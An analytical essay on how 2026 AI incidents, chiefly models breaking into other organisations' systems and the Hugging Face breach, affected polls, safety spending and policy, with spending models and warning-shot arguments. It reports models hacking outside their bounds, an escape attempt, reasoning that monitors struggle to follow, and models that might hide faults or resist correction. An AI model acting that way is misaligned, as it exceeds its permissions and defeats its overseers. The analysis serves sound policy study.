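Quinnipiac University asked Americans both before and after July 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, one of the few questions that a pollster repeated in the same form. In March, 55% expected more harm (Quinnipiac University, 2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) put the figure at 53% on September 30 and called it "little changed". By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted that their models had entered other organisations' systems.

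This is good evidence against a large and lasting jump, but the question is not ideal, because someone could be alarmed that AI agents had hacked a company and still not expect any effect on daily life. In the same September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That question would be a better test, but there is no spring reading to compare it with.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,277 adults, completed on September 20, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. A poll of that size has a margin of error of about three points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about four, so chance alone could explain the rise.

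If the rise was real, its timing fits September's warnings better than July's break-ins. A researcher had just left Anthropic over the danger to humanity, and 69% of those polled had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from the same few days. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its findings to a week of warnings about AI. The break-ins probably made the warnings more believable, so their effects are hard to separate. But most people learned of both from the news, and the incidents seem to have had less effect on their own than when experts explained their significance.

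People's politics also affected how they reacted. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same incidents, so the incidents alone can't explain the difference. Conservatives may have been less worried because a Republican president was promoting AI, or because they followed different news.

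Polls from later in the autumn can't yet show whether concern is fading. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) followed two weeks later. In a Fox News poll from January, 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, but the pollster and wording were different, so the five-point gap doesn't show that alarm had grown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same questions of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, but the second round came too early to measure a lasting reaction to the break-ins.

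### What voters cared about

People can worry about a danger without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled expected extinction and still ranked other issues higher. Some of them may have thought that voting couldn't prevent it, and others may have agreed with an alarming statement without thinking much about it.

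AI became more prominent in the November midterm campaign. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. The break-ins were not among these themes, although they had happened only a few months earlier.

The incident hypothesis explains only one of the three. Children's use of chatbots became a political issue largely because of deaths and lawsuits. Job losses from AI are still mostly a forecast, and belief in that forecast was already growing before the break-ins. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University found that the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in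 March 2026.

People get an electricity bill every month, whether or not anything dramatic has happened, so the bills are more like the pandemic's daily case numbers than a single event such as a flood. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

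These themes suggest that voters respond most to harm they expect to reach their own families. An incident can prompt that response if parents can identify with the victim, as they could in the chatbot deaths, but an attack on a software company's servers does not. Candidates choose subjects that win votes, however, so a campaign that says little about AI security does not prove that voters are indifferent to it.

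### Money and staff

Spending could be a better sign than polls of how much people are willing to give up for safety, since telling a pollster that AI is worrying requires no sacrifice. But the available spending figures are much weaker than the polling data. Governments, charities and companies count different things over different periods. Most of the figures below end before July 2026, so they can't show how funders responded to the break-ins, but they do cover ChatGPT's release and the warnings of 2023.

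On April 24, 2023, about a month after the open letter, Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when the United States announced its own institute. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute for 2024, and Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for one of its own. No AI disaster had occurred, so these governments were responding to forecasts and public attention.

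Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Searching government budgets for "AI safety institute" would therefore make it look as if both countries had stopped funding one, although the work continued with different priorities. It is also easy to overcount new funding, because a ministry can move an existing computer security programme under an AI safety heading and announce it as new money.

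Government budgets would respond slowly even to a frightening incident. The American fiscal year begins in October, and the president is supposed to send Congress a budget request the previous February. The request for fiscal 2027 was due five months before the July break-ins. Congress can add money later, but the first request that could fully reflect them is due in February 2027.

Philanthropists can act sooner and began much earlier. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was making grants for AI safety by 2015 and pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Stephen McAleese, who compiles figures on the field's funding and staffing, estimates that the foundation's AI safety grants totaled about $46 million in 2023. In February 2025, the foundation invited applications for roughly another $40 million of technical research, though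 there was no obvious incident to prompt it.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX makes it especially hard to measure how ChatGPT affected donations to AI safety. FTX's founders had been among the largest new donors in 2022. The company went bankrupt that November, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and its foundation closed. Grant totals around that date would reflect both any increase prompted by ChatGPT and the loss of a major donor. A foundation that depends on one family's shares may also give less when the share price falls, even if its view of the danger has not changed.

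AI developers may well spend more on safety than governments and foundations combined, but they rarely publish comparable figures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Counting the announcement as spending would have greatly overstated what the team received.

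Counting teams can also understate a company's effort. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring at about the time it reportedly disbanded its catastrophic-risk team. The monitoring's 20% overhead in computing power is the closest published figure for spending in response to an incident, but it can't be converted into dollars without knowing OpenAI's total computing use. Not all of the monitoring is additional spending on safety, because some of it would have been good security practice for any company that runs agents on its own network.

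McAleese estimates that across the whole field, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, counting both technical and policy work. Over roughly the same period, annual capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta grew from about $150 billion to about $400 billion. Both figures nearly tripled, but much of the companies' 2022 spending went on warehouses and ordinary computing, so their investment in AI grew considerably faster than the number of people working on its safety. The two staff estimates are three years apart and were made by different methods, so they can't show whether hiring jumped in 2023 or grew steadily.

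### What spending based on risk would look like

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much a country should spend on AI safety based only on the size of the danger and what the money could achieve. It treats the possibility that AI kills everyone as economists treat other risks to life. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they design safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US economic output per person, about $85,000.

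Money can't remove all of the risk, so the model needs to specify how much it can remove. Jones assumes that one catastrophe might happen at the end of a period of T years. If people spend a share s of GDP on safety in each of those years, the remaining chance of catastrophe can be written as

δ0 × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable part that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ0 is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Jones places no value on future generations.

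People then choose s to balance the pleasure of spending money on themselves against a better chance of surviving. In the baseline, s is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP over ten years. The removable part of the risk falls from 0.5% to about 0.17%, because 0.5^1.58 is about a third. Adding the 0.5% that spending cannot remove gives a total risk of 0.67%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the others at their baseline.

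| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2 |
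| Future people count as much as one extra present population | 29.5 |

The best amount to spend in this table falls when spending is more effective, because reducing the risk takes less money. It also falls, possibly to zero, when spending is very ineffective. Jones estimates that in the baseline the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of extra safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep it.

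To allow for uncertainty about all the assumptions at once, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

Jones compares these numbers with COVID-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by working less and going out less. This shows that a rich country can make a sacrifice of that size, but not that people chose the amount by estimating risk, since much of their caution followed cases and deaths. Jones also sees little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

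### How far actual spending falls short

One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, and the average from Jones's simulations is about $2.4 trillion. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an online forum post, concludes that actual spending is more than 1,000 times too small. The post gives Jones's range as 1–8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but $1.5 trillion is closer to 5%.

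Safety funding from outside the AI companies is plausibly about 1,000 times smaller than Jones's 1% of American GDP. That would be the gap if governments and foundations spent $300 million a year, which is a generous estimate given the figures above. If the companies spent another $3 billion, the total would be about 0.01% of GDP, still about 90 times smaller than Jones's figure.

Very few sets of assumptions in Jones's model justify the small amount now spent on AI safety. The best amount was zero in about a third of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in nearly two-thirds, and somewhere in between in only 1.8%. Someone who accepts the model should therefore conclude that present spending is either wasted or far too low. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for the distant future, implies that governments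 should spend much more to prevent catastrophes in general.

The model does not account for whether anyone could spend the money well. Dividing $300 billion among McAleese's 1,100 safety workers would give each over $270 million. A country that wanted to spend this much would have to start with a small fraction of it and train people for years. This weakens the case for spending 1% of GDP immediately, but it is also a reason to start before an incident makes the need obvious.

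Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praises the boldness of Jones's paper but doubts that a country can buy AI safety as a separate item. Most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also change how companies develop AI, for example by slowing it down. Safety budgets do not include the cost of a slower product launch, so actual effort could be larger than the budgeted amount. Lashkari also puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP at the time, so safety spending in Jones's baseline would have been about 16 times what the country was spending on AI itself. Lashkari puts American spending on preventing climate change, whose dangers are easier to predict, at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

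An incident can still matter in a model like this if it changes the estimate of risk, and the effect on spending can be abrupt. With Jones's other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile only when the estimated risk exceeds about 0.24%. If an incident led experts to raise their estimate from 0.2% to 0.5%, the best amount to spend would rise from nothing to 8.3% of GDP. That increase would be the right response for as long as the estimate stayed at 0.5%, even if it might look like panic to an outsider.

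News of incidents may influence experts' estimates of AI risk. Jones takes the danger seriously partly because of a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari lists the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when examples come to mind easily, among the biases that could affect such answers. If an alarming event raises experts' estimates in this way, a government that based its safety budget on those estimates would still be following incidents to some extent.

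## Whether reacting to incidents could keep AI risk in check

In 2020 Sammy Martin argued in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* that governments and individuals plan badly for disasters but react strongly to danger they can see. (X-risks, or existential risks, are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future.) Martin noted that many forecasts that March had been very gloomy. One forum user had predicted that half the world would catch the virus and 190 to 760 million would die. A few months later, the forecasters at Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. Scientists advising the British government had doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown, but more people complied than the scientists expected.

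Martin attributed the difference to awareness feedback, which held the reproduction number near 1 in the United States despite a poorly coordinated government response. European lockdowns lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Martin concluded that planning adds to the public's own reaction, so even a little foresight can turn a level epidemic into a shrinking one.

Something similar might happen with AI. In Martin's scenario, a warning sign gets slightly worse every day for a couple of years. Safety researchers raise the alarm, but most people ignore them and learn nothing from several smaller disasters. Then attitudes suddenly change, and governments restrict AI development just before the crisis, or possibly too late. Martin did not think such a reaction would always be enough. The reaction to COVID-19 could have stopped a virus with an R0 of 1.5 to 2, but would have failed against one with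 an R0 of 8.

Some early forecasts were wrong because the virus was milder than it first seemed. Early data implied that 10–20% of infected people would need hospital treatment, while a later estimate was 4.4%. Lower severity can't explain why forecasters also overestimated how fast the virus would spread, so Martin's main point still holds. But the reaction only delayed many infections, and much of the fall in the death rate came from vaccines, which caution gave developers time to produce. A late reaction to AI would similarly need to give time to people already working on a lasting solution.

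Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew a gloomier lesson from the same events. Krakovna considered a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years. By one definition, world output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year. A slow takeoff should give institutions time to learn from experience, act on warnings and agree that there is a problem. The pandemic offered the same advantages, but most institutions wasted them. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March, many people still dismissed the virus as similar to flu.

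One reply to Krakovna was that most institutions took about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if they had years to respond to AI. Developers could also study the faults of weaker AI systems and correct them before building stronger ones. Critics of this reply noted that many failures in 2020 had little to do with speed or novelty. For example, American regulators obstructed testing, and governments delayed lockdowns for weeks after simple arithmetic showed they were needed. More time would not necessarily have fixed those problems.

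Later events gave some support to both sides. Governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than they had to the original virus, but some banned travel after Omicron was already spreading at home. Institutions may therefore get better at responding to warnings like those they have seen before, but this would help less with AI if each warning is of a new kind.

### The "risk awareness" equilibrium

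After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, a new version of the feedback argument appeared in discussions of how to fund AI safety. It describes a "risk awareness" equilibrium, in which warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of warning signs, so awareness falls and effort falls with it. Effort therefore keeps returning to the level that seems adequate for the warning signs people see. If AI systems hide their faults, that level could be far too low.

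The argument implies that some donations to AI safety achieve little. A charity that pays to prevent visible incidents also makes companies and governments less worried, so they do less themselves. Work that does not affect the number of warning signs avoids this problem, such as developing ways to verify a future treaty or researching how to control much more capable systems.

How much of the charity's work is wasted depends on how strongly others react. As a hypothetical example, suppose there would be 30 visible incidents a year without any safety work. Each unit of work prevents half an incident, and companies do two units of work for every incident that still occurs. If W is the number of incidents and x is the charity's work, then

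W = 30 − 0.5 × (2W + x)

which simplifies to W = 15 − 0.25x. Without the charity, there are 15 incidents and companies do 30 units of work. If the charity adds 10 units, incidents fall to 12.5 and companies cut their work to 25 units. The total rises by only 5, so the companies' cutback cancels half of the charity's contribution. If companies did eight units of work per incident, it would cancel 80%.

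Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but the example shows that the charity's work is almost useless only if companies react very strongly. In the epidemic model, people's reactions could completely cancel an improvement because infections cause more infections. AI incidents rarely cause further incidents, so the number of incidents does not have to return to its old level after an improvement.

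The evidence is stronger for some links in the loop than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly did more after the 2026 break-ins, but polls found little lasting change in public concern. More effort does not always reduce warning signs, since closer monitoring can uncover more incidents. The evidence is weakest for the claim that companies relax when warning signs become rarer. They have loosened some commitments in quiet periods, but competition may explain that.

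The argument is also hard to test because the equilibrium moves. As models become more capable, more incidents occur for the same amount of safety work, so effort has to keep rising. On this account, the breach showed that OpenAI's effort had fallen behind. But if companies may not have reached the equilibrium yet, almost any level of effort is consistent with the argument. A better test would be to compare companies whose models have similar abilities and see whether those with fewer recent incidents spend less on safety.

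### Whether preventing small incidents could backfire

If small incidents prompt people to prepare for larger ones, preventing the small ones could leave everyone less prepared. The equilibrium argument divides AI development into three stages. In the first, models can't take over the world even without special controls. In the second, they could unless controls stop them, and in the third, controls no longer work. Visible failures are useful in the first stage but could be disastrous afterwards. The tentative conclusion is that companies should wait until the second stage to use some methods of containing AI, while researchers develop them in advance.

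The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) had already made a more extreme version of this case in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk lets her climb higher, so she falls further. They argue that AI safety measures have the same effect if a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and the measures postpone the first failure.

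The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safeguard, a failure is certain and would kill 10 people, and that with it, any failure would come later and kill 100. If the later failure is also certain, the safeguard leads to 90 more deaths. But the safeguard is worth having whenever the chance of the later failure is below 10%. At 5%, for example, it reduces expected deaths from 10 to 5.

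Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to make failure so unlikely. Safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and they must be precise, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain.

Preventing the first disaster can also be right even when worse ones will follow. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village means the first successful attack will be larger, but it saves 2,000 lives. They reply that the village's destruction might lead the town to improve its defences. Their case against safety measures is much stronger if small disasters reliably lead to better protection, but the record of past disasters is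 too mixed to show that they do.

There are practical objections too. Nobody knows when the first stage will end, and a company that waits too long to use its controls may not get another chance. Staff also need practice with the controls, since people who have never handled an alert may mishandle the first important one. Small incidents can also harm people who did not agree to be put at risk so that others could learn.

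Companies could instead prevent the harm and publish what they prevented. Governments would still learn about a model's failed attempt to escape. This would remove much, but perhaps not all, of the conflict between safety and awareness. In the hurricane experiments, people who heard about harmless near misses sometimes took fewer precautions. A company would therefore also need to explain what could have happened.

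### What a warning shot needs to succeed

A 2026 framework lists eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective limits on AI. The event must be likely, and early enough for people to respond. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected, and people must blame AI for it. They must also turn against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready. The table applies the last seven conditions to the Hugging Face breach and to a pandemic started with AI's help.

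| Condition | Hugging Face breach | Pandemic started with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Early enough | Yes | Uncertain: governments might be too busy with the disease |
| Vivid | Weakly: nobody was hurt | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes for the public, less so for experts | Yes |
| Blamed on AI | Yes: OpenAI admitted it | Doubtful |
| Turns people against AI development | Little sign of this in polls | Doubtful |
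| Policy ready | Partly | Partly, but mainly for disease control |

AI might not be blamed for a pandemic it helped cause, because investigators might never find out about its role. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. An attacker could hide their use of AI by spreading questions across several accounts, or by using a downloaded model that no company monitors. Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, people might still want more AI to help design vaccines.

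Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but whether people remember them depends on how much they disrupt daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. A less sophisticated attack on the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 caused fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States, although the hackers never reached the pipeline's control systems. If such attacks became steadily more common, people might get used to them, and companies would argue that defenders need better AI.

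Two of the conditions are hard to meet together. An event has to surprise people to change their minds, but they also need to understand what it means. Someone who has never heard that developers could lose control of AI may see the Hugging Face breach as ordinary hacking and ask only for better passwords. Researchers have to explain the danger in advance without making the event seem so predictable that nobody reacts.

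International rules need even more favourable conditions. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) compares the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. COVID-19 was large and urgent enough to prompt such rules, but governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines. WannaCry was small enough for technical experts to coordinate much of the response without negotiations between national leaders.

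Three cases are too few to show which conditions are essential, but they show that a larger disaster won't necessarily produce a better response. If an AI disaster hurt the United States but not China, or the reverse, the two countries might blame each other.

### Whether a disaster would bring strong restrictions

Some people think the pandemic is the wrong comparison because it had no obvious culprit. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, forum user lc (2022) argued that people react much more strongly when they can blame a company. After Three Mile Island, stricter rules made new nuclear plants too expensive to build in the United States, although no deaths were conclusively linked to the accident. On this view, if an AI developer caused millions of deaths, politicians would compete to condemn it, and new rules could almost shut down AI research.

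Nuclear regulation was already tightening before the accident, so that example is weaker evidence than it appears. But California's quick suspension of Cruise's driverless permits supports the point about blame.

Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, replied to lc that nobody knows whether a disaster would slow AI development or speed it up. Bensinger expected a warning shot to lead to success only if governments were already close to handling the problem well. Another reader imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts blamed on an AI system and others on human hackers or an accident. A year later there might be good evidence that the AI system caused it, but by then the explosion would no longer be news.

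lc did not claim that the response would be wise. The likeliest model was the American reaction to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which included airport security, larger intelligence budgets and what lc called "a war in the wrong country". A government could impose heavy burdens on AI companies without making AI much safer. It could also exempt its own armed forces, or push research into other countries.

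After COVID-19, some people in AI safety expected governments to restrict gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. They thought this would be far easier than restricting AI, because relatively few scientists do such research and much less money depends on it. By 2022 they saw almost no progress. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. Strong restrictions can therefore come years after a disaster, and a change of government may matter as much as the disaster.

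The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, is more pessimistic. In it, *Will there be warning shots?* calls the idea that a large shock would bring the world to its senses "a fantasy", but still recommends preparing to use any warning that comes. This is sensible even if lc is right, because preparation also affects whether strong restrictions would be good ones.

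### When feedback can control a danger

Reacting to COVID-19 worked as well as it did because several conditions held at once. People received new information every day and could change their behaviour immediately. Staying at home protected the person who did it, and most infections were not fatal. Caution also reduced the harm that had prompted it.

Martin suggested that COVID-19 may have been the first widespread disaster that people controlled through this kind of feedback, because it unfolded over months and governments could track it almost in real time. Serious AI incidents, by contrast, are too rare for a government to adjust its rules month by month. Minor incidents are common, but they often have different causes from serious ones.

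More frequent updates could even make people less alarmed if each change is small. In experiments by the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people thought climate change had a greater impact when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw its gradually rising temperature. Similarly, reports that a model has crossed a defined limit may get more attention than a series of slightly higher test scores.

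A slow response is dangerous if risk is growing quickly. Consider a hypothetical case in which AI risk doubles every six months and a law takes 18 months to have any effect. Risk doubles three times during the delay, so it is 2³, or eight, times higher when the law arrives. The general formula is

growth during the delay = 2^(length of delay / doubling time)

| Time before the response takes effect | Risk doubles every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
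|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 18 months | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |

If the law in the first example cut risk by three-quarters, risk would still be twice as high as when legislators started work, and four times as high six months later. To keep risk steady, the law would have to stop the growth or become stricter every six months. No one knows whether AI risk is growing at close to this rate. AI systems' abilities have grown quickly, but better safeguards can offset some of the added danger.

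Companies can act faster than legislatures, but only if they notice the problem. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, OpenAI did not know about some of its models' hacks for weeks, and other overworked laboratories would probably be just as slow. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to rogue models with the AI Kill Switch Act, which *AI #179 Part 2* describes as only 15 pages long. If the bill does not pass before a new Congress begins in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

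Self-interest is a weaker motive for caution with AI than it was with the virus. A reader raised this objection to Martin in 2020, arguing that people isolated mainly to protect themselves and might not react the same way when caution mostly helps others. An AI company does have selfish reasons to prevent visible failures, which can lead to lawsuits and lost customers. But it would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, while it would bear the full loss from falling behind a competitor.

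Countries have a stronger selfish motive. Economists value avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, so removing such a risk from 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. A government is more likely to act on this motive if it believes the estimate and doesn't expect other countries to take advantage of its caution.

Reacting to incidents also works only if the harm is recoverable. A person who becomes careless and catches a mild illness can be more careful next time, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. Martin found some reassurance in the many nuclear near misses that did not lead to war. In an interview that Martin quotes, Sandberg considered whether humanity had just been lucky. If close calls usually led to wars that left no survivors, people alive today would probably find few close calls in their past, especially from the years with the most warheads.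 But close calls seem to have been more common at the height of the Cold War. This is modest evidence that people tend to stop such crises at the last moment, though those people were officers and leaders who knew what a nuclear war would do.

With AI, the last moment may be hard to recognise. A capable model could behave well until it had enough access to resist correction, so incidents might be rare just before the danger was greatest. Another critic of Martin thought that even a timely ban might last only a few years, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power.

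Finally, the response has to address the danger that matters most. During the pandemic, staying at home reduced infections of every severity, but after an AI incident a company can fix only the fault that caused it and leave related faults in place. Similarly, a ban on fake sexual images protects people from a serious harm but does almost nothing to prevent loss of control. The European Commission's questions about the 2026 break-ins address a broader danger, because an environment that contains one misbehaving model should also help to contain others.

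### Triggers tied to tests

Developers can avoid much of the delay by deciding in advance which test result will require which safeguard. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a recent example. OpenAI warned in August that the model might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability, and further tests confirmed this on September 1. In those tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on both, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI released the model with stronger protections two days after the confirmation (*Safety overview*, OpenAI, 2026).

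A trigger for safeguards should allow for the time they take to install. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months and safeguards take three months to install, a company that waits for the dangerous level will be unprotected for three months. It should instead start installing them when the ability reaches about 71% of that level, since 2^(−3/6) is about 0.71. If the safeguards take 18 months, it should start at one-eighth of the level. In practice, test scores rarely track danger this closely, so the company would need an extra margin.

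Triggers work badly when the company they would restrict also decides whether they have been met. In July, Platformer reported that AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face breach showed that OpenAI's models were at the Critical level. OpenAI did not assign that level to any model until September, and then only to Astra, which was not involved in the breach. People could reasonably disagree about whether one breach was enough to meet the definition, but an outside tester with access to the models could have made that judgement with less to lose.

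Tests also become less reliable if models hide what they are doing. OpenAI's report on Astra found a substantial decline in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning, according to InfoQ. A model might then pass a test for reasons its testers don't understand. Testers can compare models' actions with their reasoning and look for unexpected behaviour outside the test.

Safeguards can become unpopular even when a company had good reason to introduce them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's protections may mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. Customers notice these false alarms but rarely see the attacks that the safeguards prevent, so a company without a recent incident to point to may find it hard to justify keeping the safeguards.

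### Rules prepared in advance

Governments can also write rules before they have the political support to adopt them. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, with agreed limits on unacceptable AI risks and separate parts that negotiators can combine to suit the crisis. Their example is a 2016 international agreement to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Its supporters had drafted it years before enough governments would accept it.

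They also want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers, with conditions for their use set beforehand and subject to democratic control. Companies would prepare ways to shut down a model or repair it quickly, and officials in rival countries would have direct lines of communication. These measures could shorten a response from months to days if officials test them regularly and keep funding them. Governments can easily neglect such preparations in quiet years, as pandemic plans show.

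Drafting a treaty in advance doesn't make governments willing to sign it. Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States has little reason to accept international limits on its AI companies, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. They suggest postponing the hardest questions about enforcement until governments are ready to approve an agreement. This makes a treaty easier to draft, but negotiators might then have to settle those questions during an emergency, when they would have the least time.
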